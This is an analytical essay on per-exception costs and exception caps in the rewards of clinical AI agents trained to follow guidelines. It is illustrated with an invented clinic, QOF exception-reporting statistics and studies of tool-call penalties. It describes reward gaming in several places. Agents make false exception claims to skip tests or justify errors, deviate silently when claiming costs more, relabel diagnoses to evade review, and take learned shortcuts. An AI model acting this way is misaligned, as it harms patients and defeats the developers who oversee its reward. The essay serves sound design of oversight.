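# Per-exception costs and exception caps for clinical AI agents

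## Clinical agents, guidelines and claimed exceptions

A clinical AI agent is a program, now usually a large language model with access to tools, that works through a patient's case step by step, asking questions, ordering tests, and recommending a treatment. Developers often train such agents to follow clinical practice guidelines, the written recommendations that medical societies and health authorities publish for specific conditions. Guidelines fit most patients but not all, so an agent needs a way to claim an exception when the case calls for it. If claiming one is too easy, the agent can use exceptions to skip work or cover a mistake. Designers could limit this by subtracting a fixed cost from the agent's reward for each exception it claims, or by capping the number it may claim in a month or quarter.

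### What a guideline leaves out

Waldfahrer (2016), in *Implementation of study results in guidelines and adherence to guidelines*, uses the German medical societies' definition of guidelines as recommendations that experts draw up systematically to help doctors and patients decide on suitable care. Guidelines do not settle that decision. Waldfahrer also recalls a lecturer who argued in the 1990s that medicine has "no standard patient with standard disease" and should refuse to define treatment standards. Waldfahrer calls that a historical misjudgement, since guidelines are now an established part of medicine. The lecturer's premise about patients still seems right, though.

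Some exceptions are easy to foresee. *Lessons learned in the development of process quality indicators for cancer care* (Higashi, 2010) gives the example that a patient with a heart attack should get aspirin on admission unless the patient is allergic to it. A guideline author can write the allergy into the rule, and software can look it up in the record.

Other exceptions are much harder to write down. Kaul and Khurshid (2026), in *Position*, discuss a published case of an 87-year-old woman with atrial fibrillation, high blood pressure, low potassium and heart failure. Her legs were swollen, her gait was unsteady, she often missed her pills, and her heart had recently begun to pump less well. OpenEvidence, an AI service that grounds its answers in guidelines and similar documents, recommended raising her dose of furosemide (a drug that drains fluid) and adding two further kinds of heart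 drug. Her physician had noticed that another of her drugs, diltiazem, was causing the swelling. The furosemide prescribed for the swelling was lowering her potassium. The physician's plan, which worked, was to replace the diltiazem, cut the furosemide, add nothing, and move one drug to a once-daily form so that she had fewer pills to remember.

Kaul and Khurshid chose this single case to make a point, but their explanation is plausible: guideline authors write for human readers, so they keep the decision trees simple, and a simple tree doesn't work well for a problem that arose from the order of earlier doctors' prescriptions.

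A *guideline deviation* is any clinical action that differs from the applicable guideline's recommendation. A *justified deviation* is one that serves the patient better than following the guideline would. The *base rate* is the share of guideline-governed decisions in which deviation is justified.

### How agents learn to follow guidelines

In reinforcement learning, an agent acts, a scoring rule returns a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The agent's *policy* is its rule for choosing an action in each situation. *Penalized Q-Learning for Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2011) explains that in a clinic, a policy is a treatment regimen.

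GUIDER is a recent method for putting guidelines into the reward. Bhatt and Zitnik (2026), in *Latent Decision Flow Rewards for Clinical Guideline Reasoning*, trained it mainly on cancer cases. The model writes out a decision flow, meaning the chain of conditions and actions behind its recommendation, and then gives an answer. Its reward is

reward = A + λ·A·P

where A is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise, P measures how closely the flow resembles guideline-consistent ones, and λ is a weight of 0.2. Because A multiplies P, a model that recites the guideline and gets the answer wrong earns nothing.

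Bhatt and Zitnik set that condition because fine-tuning a mid-sized model to imitate one reference path per case, as well as the answer, raised its guideline adherence from 53.1 to 71.3 but lowered its accuracy from 78.0 to 64.0. GUIDER reached 73.5 on adherence and 82.5 on accuracy. The fine-tuned model's accuracy fell partly because it was trained on one path where several were valid. The test cases themselves come from guideline decision trees, so the fall is not evidence that deviating from guidelines helps patients. Because the cases come from those trees, GUIDER also makes no allowance for a justified deviation: if the best treatment for a patient differs from the answer key, choosing it sets A to 0.

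Other projects also reward agreement with guidelines. *MedGuideX* (2026) turns guidelines into small executable programs and bases the reward on whether the model's answer matches the program's output. *Towards Precision Therapy in Hepatocellular Carcinoma* (2026) describes a liver-cancer model whose reward combines guideline consistency with accuracy, interpretability and evidence.

Evaluators score in much the same way. In *A Decade-Scale Benchmark Evaluating LLMs' Clinical Practice Guidelines Detection and Adherence*, Tan, Dai and colleagues (2026) built CPGBench, a test rather than a training method, which covers 32,155 recommendations from 3,418 guideline documents. For each recommendation, they generated a conversation between a patient and a clinician, cut it off just before the clinician applies the recommendation, and had the tested model continue. A second model scored the reply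 1 if it included the recommendation and 0 if it did not. Eight models released between April 2024 and August 2025 scored from 21.8% to 63.2%.

Those models are old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current agents. The scoring rule matters more here, because it gives a 0 both when the model missed the recommendation and when it had a good reason to leave it out. This causes little trouble within CPGBench, because Tan and colleagues built each conversation around a recommendation that applies. If a developer used the same check as a reward on real patients, the agent would lose points for good deviations.

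### With no exceptions, or with free ones

The simplest design gives the agent no way to deviate without penalty. *Deep Offline Reinforcement Learning for Real-world Treatment Optimization Applications* (2023) treats guidelines as a constraint on the treatment policy and notes that designers can set the tolerance for violations to zero. Zero tolerance may be right for a firm safety rule, such as a maximum dose. But an agent under a zero-tolerance heart-failure guideline could not have matched the physician's plan for the 87-year-old without losing reward.

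The obvious repair is to let the agent make an *exception claim*, an explicit statement that the case warrants deviating from the guideline. The scoring rule then does not count the deviation as a violation, so the agent can give good care without losing reward. But the agent can also make a *false claim*, an exception claim for a deviation that is not justified, and if claims carry no penalty, nothing in the reward discourages this.

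An agent will sometimes make a false claim without bad intent, because it is wrong about the patient. *Scalable Evaluation of Medical AI using Evidence-based Practice Recommendations* (2026) reports cases in which models were given the relevant guideline text and still wrote plans that contradicted it. In some of these cases, the model misread a laboratory cutoff or recommended something the guideline discourages for that subgroup of patients. A language model sorted the errors into types and no clinician checked its work, so the categories are rough. An agent that makes such a mistake and can claim exceptions freely may well claim one to justify it.

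Training can also teach shortcuts directly. In *Safe Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Turn Clinical Agents*, Murphy and Saenz (2026) trained agents in simulated clinics where each question to the patient carried a small penalty and the reward otherwise depended on the final action. Average reward often rose, but some agents achieved this by committing to an action after a single question, which works for common cases and fails in rare emergencies. The simulations were simple, and one held-out test set had only two high-risk cases, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Still, if agents could claim exceptions without a penalty, one with this habit could relabel a skipped test as a judgement about the patient.

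The agent's decisions depend on its *perceived gain*, which is how much more reward it expects from deviating than from complying. The perceived gain can differ from the patient's true benefit, and most of the difficulty in limiting exceptions comes from this difference.

### A price or a cap

Let e be 1 when the agent makes an exception claim on a decision and 0 when it does not, and let r be the reward the decision would otherwise earn. A *per-exception cost*, or price, of c changes the reward to

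r − c·e

An *exception cap*, or budget, of K leaves the reward alone and limits the total over the T decisions in a period:

e₁ + e₂ + … + e_T ≤ K

If each claimed exception reduces the agent's reward by a fixed penalty, the agent can always claim another when it expects to gain more than the penalty. A cap of K exceptions instead lets the agent make up to K claims without penalty and blocks any further claims.

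Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026) draw the same distinction for safety rules in *GPAgentBench-2K*, a benchmark of general-practice consultations, and oppose penalties. If a developer encodes a safety requirement as a penalty, they argue, the agent will break the requirement whenever the reward for accuracy is large enough. This is a good objection where violations are never acceptable. It is weaker for exceptions, because the agent should accept the penalty when an exception would greatly benefit the patient. A penalty therefore works only if the agent judges that benefit correctly.

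Nobody seems to have published a clinical agent with a per-exception cost or a cap on exceptions, at least among machine-learning preprints up to December 2026, though a commercial developer could be using one privately. The closest existing approaches all limit something other than exception claims.

Murphy and Saenz assign a cost to questions, and *Language Agents for Hypothesis-driven Clinical Decision Making with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) assigns one to tests. In one experiment, the researchers set the cost of a routine blood count at 10, while every other test cost between 0 and 1. After retraining, the agent ordered the blood count in 2.5% of cases, down from 19.2%, and one measure of its diagnostic performance fell from 84.1 to 81.9. So a trained agent does respond to a cost on a particular action, and performs somewhat worse when that action was useful. But a blood count is easy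 to identify, and it is much harder to tell whether a deviation is justified. The experiment does not test how a cost works when that kind of judgment is needed.

The closest clinical analogue to a cap is the limit on expected test spending in GPAgentBench-2K's formal objective. Chen and colleagues also let agents refer a patient to a specialist, which resembles claiming an exception because the agent declares the case unsuitable for routine handling. Claude Sonnet 4.6 missed 77.1% of the necessary referrals, while Kimi K2.6 missed 40.3% but failed to manage 71.8% of the patients who needed no referral. Newer models may do better. *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents* (2026) weights an unnecessary handoff to a human at 1 and a missed one at 5, but it uses these weights only to score agents, and the 5 is not based on any measurement of harm.

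The best formal model of an exception cap comes from outside medicine. In *Budgeting Discretion*, Pokharel, Das and Fowler (2026) model a caseworker in homelessness services who follows a default rule but can override it up to K times over T periods. The mathematics applies fairly directly to a clinical agent, but the data apply less well because they describe human caseworkers.

### Exception reporting by GPs

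Human doctors have been able to claim exceptions to clinical targets for years. The Quality and Outcomes Framework (QOF) pays general practices for meeting targets such as controlling blood pressure in patients with hypertension. The BMA's *Quality and outcomes framework (QOF)* (2026), a guide from the doctors' union, describes it as a voluntary annual scheme in England, Wales and Northern Ireland. When a target does not suit a patient, the practice can exclude the patient from the calculation. Doctors long called this exception reporting, and NHS England's *Quality and Outcomes Framework guidance for 2026/27* (2026) now calls it a personalised care adjustment.

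The guidance accepts six grounds. The treatment may be clinically unsuitable, which NHS England expects to be the main reason, or the patient may have declined it. The patient may have ignored at least two invitations (three for cervical screening). For a few targets, the service may not be available locally. The last two grounds cover patients who joined the practice or were diagnosed too recently for the practice to have taken the measurements or reached the target. An older Scottish list, which *Incentivised chronic disease management and the inverse equity hypothesis* reproduces, gives lowering cholesterol in someone with liver disease as an example of unsuitable treatment.

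Clinicians must decide on adjustments patient by patient and record the reason, which the body that pays the practice may inspect. The guidance on adjustments doesn't mention a charge per exception or a maximum number of exceptions.

A practice can gain points by claiming exceptions, and the only drawbacks are the paperwork and the chance that someone checks. Points are awarded in proportion to how far the practice's achievement lies between a lower and an upper threshold. One hypertension target is worth 38 points, with thresholds of 40% and 85%. Suppose a practice meets it for 70 of 100 patients. It earns (70 − 40) / (85 − 40) × 38, or about 25.3 points. If it then claims exceptions for 10 of the other 30 patients, its achievement rises to 70 out of 90, or 77.8%, and it earns about 31.9 points.

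*Does the quality and outcomes framework reduce psychiatric admissions* treats exception reporting as a possible sign of either good care or gaming. *Practice size, caseload, deprivation and quality of care* describes how, in the early years, overseers asked for verification when a practice's rate looked unusually high or low, though the median rate after the first year was below 6%. A review of reviews, *The impact of primary care funding on health inequalities*, found that practices were slightly more likely to except patients who were older or poorer or who had several illnesses, and that excepted patients were more likely to die in the following year. On its own, this pattern could equally mean that practices were giving up on difficult patients or that they were sparing very sick people pointless treatment.

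Higashi describes another method, which keeps the exceptional patient in the calculation and counts the care as given if the doctor documents a reason. This is the closest match to an exception claim as defined above. Scorers can also set the target below 100% and not ask about individual cases. The QOF's 85% threshold has this effect, because a practice can miss 15 patients in 100, for any reason, and still collect full points.

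The QOF shows that an exception channel with no per-exception cost and no cap can run for years without every patient becoming an exception. It is doubtful how much this should reassure us about AI agents. A GP has a duty of care, a licence to lose and colleagues who read the notes, whereas an agent in training has its reward, and training can try thousands of cases to find what increases that reward.

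### An invented clinic

The following sections use one made-up example, with numbers chosen to keep the arithmetic easy. An agent makes 1,000 decisions covered by guidelines in a quarter. Gains are relative to following the guideline, in the same units as the agent's reward.

| Decisions | Gain the agent perceives, each | True gain to the patient, each | True total if the agent deviates |
|---|---|---|---|
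| 800 with no reason to deviate | none | none | the agent complies |
| 20 justified, large | 10 | 10 | 200 |
| 20 justified, medium | 4 | 4 | 80 |
| 20 justified, small | 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 140 not justified | 2 | −3 | −420 |

A gain of 10 might come from avoiding a severe allergic reaction, and a gain of 1 from sparing a frail patient one more daily pill. The 140 could be cases in which the agent skips a follow-up test, where the reward includes the effort saved but not the harm done.

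The base rate is 60 in 1,000, or 6%. An agent with perfect judgement would deviate only in those 60 cases, for a total gain of 300. If claims have no cost, the clinic's agent deviates whenever it perceives a gain. It makes 200 claims, of which 140 are false, and the total is 300 − 420 = −120, although the agent perceives a gain of 580 for the quarter. A flat ban on deviations would produce a total of 0, so in this clinic it does better than allowing claims at no cost, but it gives up all 300 points of possible benefit.

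The agent judges the justified cases here exactly right, which is a generous assumption. All its mistakes are in the group of 140, where it perceives a gain of 2 from each false claim. That value is awkward because the agent then ranks a false claim above a small justified deviation and below a medium one.

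## How a cost per exception changes what an agent does

### The threshold rule

Suppose the developer of the invented clinic's agent starts charging a cost c per exception claim, and let g be the perceived gain from deviating. Claiming the exception is then worth g − c more than complying, so an agent that maximises its expected reward claims only if

g > c

The rule assumes that one claim has no effect on later decisions, which is true of a price but not of a cap.

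The agent's third option is to deviate without claiming an exception. If the scoring rule subtracts v for an unclaimed violation and catches a fraction q of them, a silent deviation is worth g − q·v on average, so the agent will claim exceptions only while the cost per exception, c, is below q·v. For example, if the penalty is 4 and the scorer catches half of unclaimed violations, any cost above 2 would teach the agent to stop claiming exceptions and deviate anyway. The invented clinic example assumes that the scorer catches enough violations to prevent this.

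Usually the agent is unsure whether a deviation will help. Say it believes that deviating will bring a benefit b with probability p and do harm h otherwise. Then g = p·b − (1 − p)·h, and the threshold rule becomes

p > (h + c) / (b + h)

Suppose an exception has a possible benefit of 10 and a possible harm of 3. With no cost per exception, the agent deviates once it is 23% sure that deviating is right. A cost of 3 raises that threshold to 46%. The agent therefore needs more certainty before it deviates, and if the cost is as large as the benefit, it never deviates.

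### Paying to abstain

Engineers worked out nearly the same rule decades ago for machines that read printed characters. Chow (1957) weighted errors, correct readings and rejections separately, where a rejection means the machine declines to name the character. Chow's rule, published in its best-known form in 1970, gives the point at which declining is worthwhile.

Charoenphakdee, Cui and colleagues (2020), in *Classification with Rejection Based on Cost-sensitive Classification*, assign a cost of 1 to a wrong answer, 0 to a right answer, and c to abstaining, where c is below 0.5. If the classifier's most likely answer has probability p, answering costs 1 − p on average, so the classifier should abstain when p ≤ 1 − c. With c at 0.2, it answers only when it is more than 80% sure. Charoenphakdee and colleagues point out that the classifier doesn't need an accurate p to do this. It should answer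 whether the true p is 0.88 or 0.96, because both are above 0.8. Similarly, an agent with a cost of 3 per exception needs to know only whether the gain exceeds 3.

The comparison fails because an agent that claims an exception goes on to treat the patient, and a mistaken claim can do harm that c doesn't reflect. A classifier that abstains hands the case to somebody else, so a needless abstention adds only c.

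*Abstaining Classification When Error Costs are Unequal and Unknown* notes that Chow's rule is optimal only with exact probabilities, which nobody has in practice. *Multiple Reject Thresholds for Improving Classification Reliability* (2000) shows that when those probabilities contain errors, the rule no longer gives the best trade-off between mistakes and rejections. The matching error for a clinical agent is that the gain it perceives differs from the patient's true benefit. The threshold rule still describes what such an agent will do, but the result may be bad for patients.

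### Why the cost changes the best policy

Developers often add rewards during training to help an agent learn faster, which is called reward shaping, but some of these rewards have odd results. Klassen's lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016) describe a bicycle that loses 1 point per move and earns 100 at its goal. If the developer adds 3 points for each move in the right direction, the bicycle scores more by riding in circles to collect the bonus than by reaching the goal. Klassen also quotes a 1998 experiment in which a simulated bicycle rode in circles 20 to 50 metres in radius for this reason.

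Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which additions are safe. Give every state s a number Φ(s), called its potential. When the agent moves from s to s′, add

F = γ·Φ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, the weight on rewards one step later. The bicycle now loses the bonus again whenever it turns back. In general, this addition lowers the long-run value of every action available in state s by the same amount, Φ(s), so the best action remains the best. *Reward Shaping*, a set of lecture notes, makes the same point about an action's advantage, meaning its value relative to the best action available. Potential-based shaping leaves every advantage unchanged.

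A cost per exception lowers the value of claiming an exception and leaves the value of complying unchanged, so it changes the advantages. It works because the agent never gets the points back. If the clinic's developer instead deducted 3 points when the agent opened a claim and returned them when the case closed, the scheme would be potential-based (with γ at 1, Φ is −3 while a claim is open and 0 otherwise). It would have no effect on the best policy, because the deduction and the refund would cancel out.

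Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of addition can make the agent's best policy a bad one by the original reward, unless the developer knows more about the task. A cost per exception is partly meant to change the best policy, because the original reward overrates false claims and the cost offsets this. The cost helps only if the agent's reward or judgement is already wrong. If the clinic's agent judged every gain correctly, it would earn the full 300 points with no cost and only 280 with a cost of 3.

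### The clinic under a price

The table applies the threshold rule to the clinic's 1,000 decisions. The true total doesn't subtract the cost per exception, c, because c only lowers the agent's score and doesn't itself harm patients. A *suppressed deviation* is a justified deviation that the agent doesn't make because of c.

| Cost per claim | Claims | False claims | Suppressed deviations | True total for patients |
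|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 200 | 140 | 0 | −120 |
| 1.5 | 180 | 140 | 20 | −140 |
| 3 | 40 | 0 | 20 | 280 |
| 5 | 20 | 0 | 40 | 200 |
| above 10 | 0 | 0 | 60 | 0 |

A cost of 1.5 points per exception is worse than no cost. It removes the 20 small justified deviations, which look worth 1 point each, and leaves all 140 false claims, which look worth 2 points each. A manager who tracked only the number of claims would see it fall from 200 to 180 and might think the cost was helping.

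Raising the cost per exception slightly removes the claims whose perceived gain is right at the threshold. This helps patients only if those claims do harm on average. In the clinic, patients lose 20 points as the cost passes 1, are spared 420 points of harm as it passes 2, then lose 80 points as it passes 4 and 200 as it passes 10. Any cost between 2 and 4 gives the best total, though a developer would need audited cases to find that range.

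The drop at 1.5 depends on the agent claiming an exception exactly when the perceived gain exceeds the cost, but trained policies usually have some randomness. Suppose the agent claims with probability 1 / (1 + e^(−(g − c)/0.5)), which rises smoothly as the perceived gain g passes the cost c. Over the 200 decisions with a perceived gain, the true total is then about −115 with no cost, −22 at a cost of 1.5 and 221 at a cost of 3. The low cost now helps because it deters about a quarter of the false claims. Setting the cost too low is therefore riskiest with an agent that responds very precisely to its reward.

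### When one price can separate true claims from false ones

A single cost per exception separates justified deviations from false claims perfectly only if every justified deviation has a larger perceived gain than every false claim. The developer can then set the cost anywhere between the largest perceived gain from a false claim and the smallest from a justified deviation. The clinic narrowly fails this condition because its small justified deviations have smaller perceived gains than its false claims. It loses only 20 points out of 300, since the exceptions it gives up are the least valuable.

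The outcome is much worse if false claims look more rewarding. In the next table, only the apparent value of a false claim changes. The patients are the same, and each false claim still does 3 points of harm.

| Cost per claim | True total if a false claim looks worth 2 | If it looks worth 6 | If it looks worth 12 |
|---|---|---|---|
| below 1 | −120 | −120 | −120 |
| 1 to 2 | −140 | −140 | −140 |
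| 2 to 4 | 280 | −140 | −140 |
| 4 to 6 | 200 | −220 | −220 |
| 6 to 10 | 200 | 200 | −220 |
| 10 to 12 | 0 | 0 | −420 |
| above 12 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

If a false claim looks worth 6 to the agent, the developer can still keep the 20 large exceptions by setting the cost between 6 and 10. If it looks worth 12, no cost does better than banning exceptions outright. Each increase in the cost eliminates more of the justified claims, and at a cost of 11 the agent makes only false ones.

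This could happen if the reward gives a lot of credit for something the agent can easily get by making a false claim, such as a shorter consultation. It could also happen if the agent has learned that a lenient grader rewards confident departures from the guideline. Raising the cost per exception doesn't fix either problem. The developer has to correct the reward or find evidence, other than the agent's own estimate, about which claims are false.

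### Costs that vary with the claim

If the developer can tell different kinds of deviation apart, each kind can have its own cost. *Regression with Cost-based Rejection* (2023) describes a version of Chow's rule in which the cost of abstaining, c(x), depends on the case x, so the threshold becomes 1 − c(x). The work on multiple reject thresholds proposes a separate threshold for each class of data when the probabilities contain errors, and cites a proof that this gives a better trade-off than a single threshold.

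Suppose every small justified deviation spares a frail patient a daily pill, and every false claim skips a follow-up test. A cost of 0.5 for dropping a pill and 3 for any other exception would allow all 60 justified deviations and stop all 140 false claims, earning the full 300 points.

The cost for each kind of deviation from the guideline should depend on how attractive a false claim of that kind is to the agent. A common suggestion is to charge more for more drastic deviations, which seems right where a mistake would be catastrophic. But distance from the guideline is a poor indicator of how attractive a false claim is, and drastic deviations can also be the most valuable ones, as when a standard drug would cause a severe allergic reaction. Grading the cost by severity also gives the agent a reason to describe a drastic deviation as a milder one.

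Another option is to penalize only the claims that a judge considers unnecessary. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested this on tool calls in *Spurious Tool Use*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model with web search and Python on 500 factual questions and 500 maths problems, and attached an irrelevant tag to the factual questions. The model learned to associate the tag with searching. On grade-school maths problems, where searching doesn't help, it searched 40.1% of the time with the tag and 0.9% without it.

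Yang and colleagues then had a second language model judge whether each tool call was necessary. Each unnecessary call subtracted 0.5 from the reward, and a correct answer added 1. After training with this penalty, the agent searched on 0.2% of the maths problems, whether or not they had the tag, and its accuracy on the tagged problems rose from 83.0% to 92.8%.

The result is encouraging but narrow. Yang and colleagues used synthetic data and one training run per condition, and they didn't compare the judge with a flat cost of 0.5 on every call. A flat cost might have worked just as well here, because they report the penalty's effect only on maths problems, which never required searching.

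For exceptions, the judge would have to decide whether a deviation is justified, which is much harder than noticing that a sum doesn't need a web search, but it doesn't have to be perfect. Suppose the judge flags a false claim with probability s and wrongly flags a justified one with probability f, and the agent can't predict which claims it will flag. The expected cost is s·c for a false claim and f·c for a justified one. The clinic's agent stops making false claims if s·c is above 2, and still makes even small justified deviations if f·c is below 1. Some value of c meets both conditions whenever f is less than half of s.

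For example, a judge that flags 80% of false claims and 20% of justified ones works with any charge between 2.5 and 5, and the clinic gets all 300 points. A flat cost is the special case in which the judge flags everything. Then s and f are both 1, and no charge satisfies both conditions. If false claims look worth 12, f has to be less than a twelfth of s, which would be hard to achieve with a judge that reads only the agent's own account of the case.

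### A ceiling on total penalties

Some reward functions limit how many points an agent can lose for violations. In *ResidencyRL*, Liévin, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) trained a version of Google's Gemini 3.5 Flash on simulated consultations. The agent can earn up to 3 points for its diagnosis, treatment plan, communication and similar qualities. It loses 2 points for inventing clinical information and 3 for a contraindicated action, such as prescribing opioids to a patient who is hiding an addiction. Liévin and colleagues add these penalties together but cap the total at 3 points.

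One contraindicated action therefore brings the agent to the limit, and further violations in that consultation add no penalty. The clamp keeps the reward between −3 and 3, which probably makes training more stable. These penalties are for violations, not exception claims, so ResidencyRL shows how a ceiling works but doesn't test the effect of penalizing exception claims. Its total also resets with each patient, which limits the problem to a single consultation.

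A ceiling over a longer period would be riskier. Suppose the clinic charges 3 points per claim but never more than 30 in a quarter. After the first ten claims, there is no further charge. An agent that plans ahead would calculate that making only the 40 large and medium claims earns it 280 − 30 = 250 points, while making all 200 earns it 580 − 30 = 550. It would make all 200, and the true total would go back to −120. The ceiling would have to be above 420 points for the 3-point charge to keep working.

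### How trained agents respond to a cost

The threshold rule describes an agent that has found the best policy for its reward. Training may not produce such an agent, so it helps to look at how agents behave when they are penalized for some other action. The best evidence comes from agents penalized for tool calls, which developers want to discourage because they take time and money.

Chen, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning When Not to Act*, trained small language models with a method called EAPO. The agent attempts each question 16 times, at least twice without tools. Let n be the number of tool calls in an attempt, n_min the fewest calls in any correct attempt, and d the share of attempts that fail. The adjusted reward is

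[d + (1 − d)·ε]·R, where ε = e^(−β·(n − n_min))

R is the ordinary reward and β sets the strength of the penalty. An attempt without tools carries no penalty. The penalty is strongest on questions where the agent least needs help. With β at 1, a correct answer that took two extra calls keeps only about 14% of its reward on a question the agent always gets right, but about 78% on a question where three quarters of the attempts fail.

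When Chen, Tang and colleagues varied β, a moderate penalty improved accuracy and a very large one reduced it, although results held up over a broad range. They give exact scores for a simpler comparison, with and without the adjustment. On HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several Wikipedia pages, the adjustment cut calls per question by 43%, from 3.49 to 1.99, and slightly raised the score for overlap with the correct answers, from 51.2 to 54.1. On a set of competition maths problems, the number of calls barely changed, from 1.06 to 1.03, but accuracy rose from 87.6% to 90.0%.

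These results show that training can make an agent more selective about an action that is penalized. Doing the same for exceptions would probably be harder than the results suggest. An unnecessary search earns the agent nothing, so even a small penalty discourages it. A false claim in the clinic earns 2 points, so only a cost per exception above 2 points discourages it. EAPO also adjusts its penalty to the difficulty of the question. The paper argues that a uniform penalty would suppress useful calls, but its comparison doesn't include one.

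In *CARE-PO*, Ye, Yao and colleagues (2026) came closer to testing different penalties. They trained one model to respond to two tags in its instructions, and the penalty for a tool call was 2.25 times as large under the "low effort" tag as under the "high effort" tag. On a benchmark of research tasks, their 9-billion-parameter model averaged 8.26 calls before training, with a success rate of 40.2%. After training, it averaged 3.42 calls with a success rate of 39.8% under the larger penalty, and 4.44 calls with a success rate of 43.8% under the smaller one.

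Most of the gap in calls came from the tags rather than the higher price. When Ye and colleagues trained the model with the same price under both tags, it still made 4.07 calls with one and 4.91 with the other. A language model judged that 21% of the calls dropped by the agent with the higher price per call had been necessary. In an extreme case of learned avoidance, a 27-billion-parameter model that Ye and colleagues trained with a rival efficiency reward ended up making almost no calls.

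ResidencyRL offers some evidence for the threshold rule in a clinical agent. Liévin and colleagues deduct points for long consultations, from 0.1 at 30 turns to 1.0 at 40. During training, the median consultation grew from about 18 turns to 23, and the longest ones went past 30. The agent seems to have accepted a small penalty when more questions were likely to improve its score.

The agent responded less clearly to the largest penalty, 3 points for a contraindicated action. In simulated cases designed to provoke unsafe behaviour, the share with such an action fell from 21.5% to 16.5%, a difference that could be due to chance. A likely reason is that the agent often didn't know the action was contraindicated, as with the patient who hides an addiction. A per-exception cost has the same weakness when the agent sincerely believes that a false claim is worth far more than that cost.

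## Setting the cost from the rate of justified deviation

Any cost between 2 and 4 per claim works for the invented clinic, but calculating that range requires a list of true gains, which no real developer would have. A developer could more plausibly estimate the base rate of justified deviation, using records of how often clinicians make exceptions and reviews of whether those exceptions were justified. The published evidence on both is about human clinicians, and most of it counts the exceptions they claimed, which may be more or fewer than their patients needed.

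### How often clinicians claim exceptions

The largest records come from the QOF, the payment scheme for general practices. Doran, Kontopantelis and colleagues (2012), in *Exempting dissenting patients from pay for performance schemes*, examined 8,229 English practices in 2008–9. For each target they calculated

exception rate = E / (E + D)

where E is the number of patients the practice excluded and D is the number of remaining patients to whom the target applied. A patient with five applicable targets counts five times, so this is a rate per decision, like the base rate.

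The median practice excluded 4.5% of patients across all 62 clinical targets. The median was 2.4% for targets that only required a measurement, 5.7% for outcomes such as controlled blood pressure, and 10.0% for treatments. The highest median for any target was 24.4%, for giving beta blockers to patients with coronary heart disease. Doran's group found a median of 5.3% for 2005–6 in an earlier paper, summarised in Contemporary Pediatrics' *Exception Reporting Improves Pay-for-Performance Benefits* (2008). The official statistics series *Quality and Outcomes Framework, 2025-26* still publishes exclusions for each practice.

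These rates include many exclusions that a clinical agent would never need to claim. For 37 of the targets, the NHS computer system recorded why the practice had excluded each patient, and the median exclusion rate was 2.7%. About 41% of these exclusions were for logistical reasons, such as the patient having only just joined the practice, 30% were because the patient refused, and fewer than a third were for clinical reasons. But none of the 37 targets covers treatment, because the system couldn't distinguish treatment refusals from contraindications. The 10.0% rate for treatment targets is probably the closest figure for an agent that recommends drugs, but any refusals it includes make it too high.

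A high claim rate can also mean that the target is bad. Two targets, one for assessing the severity of depression and one for reviewing patients with psychotic illness, accounted for over a quarter of what exception reporting cost the NHS. Many doctors found the depression target unworkable, and an advisory committee recommended dropping it in 2011. If an agent claimed exceptions to one guideline far more often than to others, the agent's developer should review that guideline before raising the cost of an exception.

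Practices can also claim fewer exceptions than are justified. A practice that has already earned full payment for a target gains nothing by recording a patient's refusal, and Doran and colleagues warn that some refusals may go unrecorded for that reason.

Override rates for hospital software are much higher. *Learning from Disagreement* (Singh, Gupta and colleagues, 2026) cites a review in which clinicians overrode 46% to 96% of medication alerts, depending on the study. These rates are shares of the alerts that appeared, and alert software is notorious for interrupting doctors over minor risks, so they are weak evidence of how often a doctor should depart from a guideline.

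Singh and colleagues also list five reasons for overriding a recommendation. The clinician may know something that isn't in the record, or may have the same facts but disagree with the recommendation. The clinic may lack time or staff, a local protocol may take precedence, or the clinician may not feel able to carry out the recommended treatment. Only the first two reasons clearly concern whether the recommendation suits the patient, and in the second the clinician may be wrong. The list comes from the company Altitude's work with clinicians, and Singh and colleagues don't count how many overrides fall under each reason.

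### Gaming in the Scottish figures

Excluding a patient raises a practice's pay only while the practice is below the target's upper threshold. Gravelle, Sutton and Ma (2007), in *Doctor Behaviour Under a Pay for Performance Contract*, used this difference to look for false claims among 916 Scottish practices in the scheme's first two years. The payment per point rose by 75% between those years, which gave practices below an upper threshold a stronger incentive to exclude patients but still gave those above it none.

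Practices that were below a target's threshold in the first year reported more exceptions to that target in the second. Gravelle and colleagues estimate from the size of the gap that these practices may have wrongly excluded 0.87% of patients, or 10.9% of all exceptions.

The gap could have an innocent explanation if practices that miss targets have sicker patients or respond by keeping better records. Gravelle and colleagues adjusted for illness, deprivation, ethnicity and rurality, which addresses much of the first possibility but not the second. The pattern was similar in England, where the 2008–9 data showed that practices that had missed full payment on a target the year before had exception rates 2.3% higher on average. No other factor mattered as much. Doran and colleagues say this raises the possibility of gaming but doesn't prove it.

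An estimate of one false claim in nine is quite reassuring, but may not apply to AI agents. Among the Scottish practices, 90.8% were above the upper thresholds, and on average they could have treated 12.4% fewer patients without losing income. Most of these doctors were doing more than the scheme paid them for, which an agent trained only on its reward has no reason to do.

The Scottish practices could also improve their scores by reporting fewer patients with the condition, which shrinks the group the target applies to. Practices that had been below a threshold did report fewer. An agent facing a cost per exception could do the same by recording a diagnosis that the guideline doesn't cover. It would then have no exception to claim, so a review limited to its claims would miss the problem.

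### How often reviewers find deviations justified

Expert review should give a better estimate of the rate of justified deviation than counting claimed exceptions. Stephen Persell and colleagues reported in 2010 that when American doctors recorded medical exceptions to quality measures, peer reviewers judged more than nine in ten of them appropriate.

A study from India, by contrast, found few deviations acceptable. In *Rationality of Prescriptions by Rational Use of Medicine Consensus Approach* (Chakraborty, Debnath and colleagues, 2023), clinicians and pharmacologists reviewed 630 prescriptions for diarrhoea and acute respiratory infections at two teaching hospitals in West Bengal. They found deviations from standard guidelines in 623 prescriptions (98.9%) and considered the deviation acceptable in only 60 (9.5% of all prescriptions).

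Much of the contrast arises because the American reviewers looked at exceptions that doctors had chosen to record with a reason, while the Indian reviewers counted every departure from the guidelines, including ones the doctor may never have noticed. Those guidelines were also written for simpler primary care cases than teaching hospitals see. So the Indian figure is closer to what a developer would find by checking all of an agent's decisions, and the American figure is closer to what a developer would find by checking only the exceptions the agent claimed.

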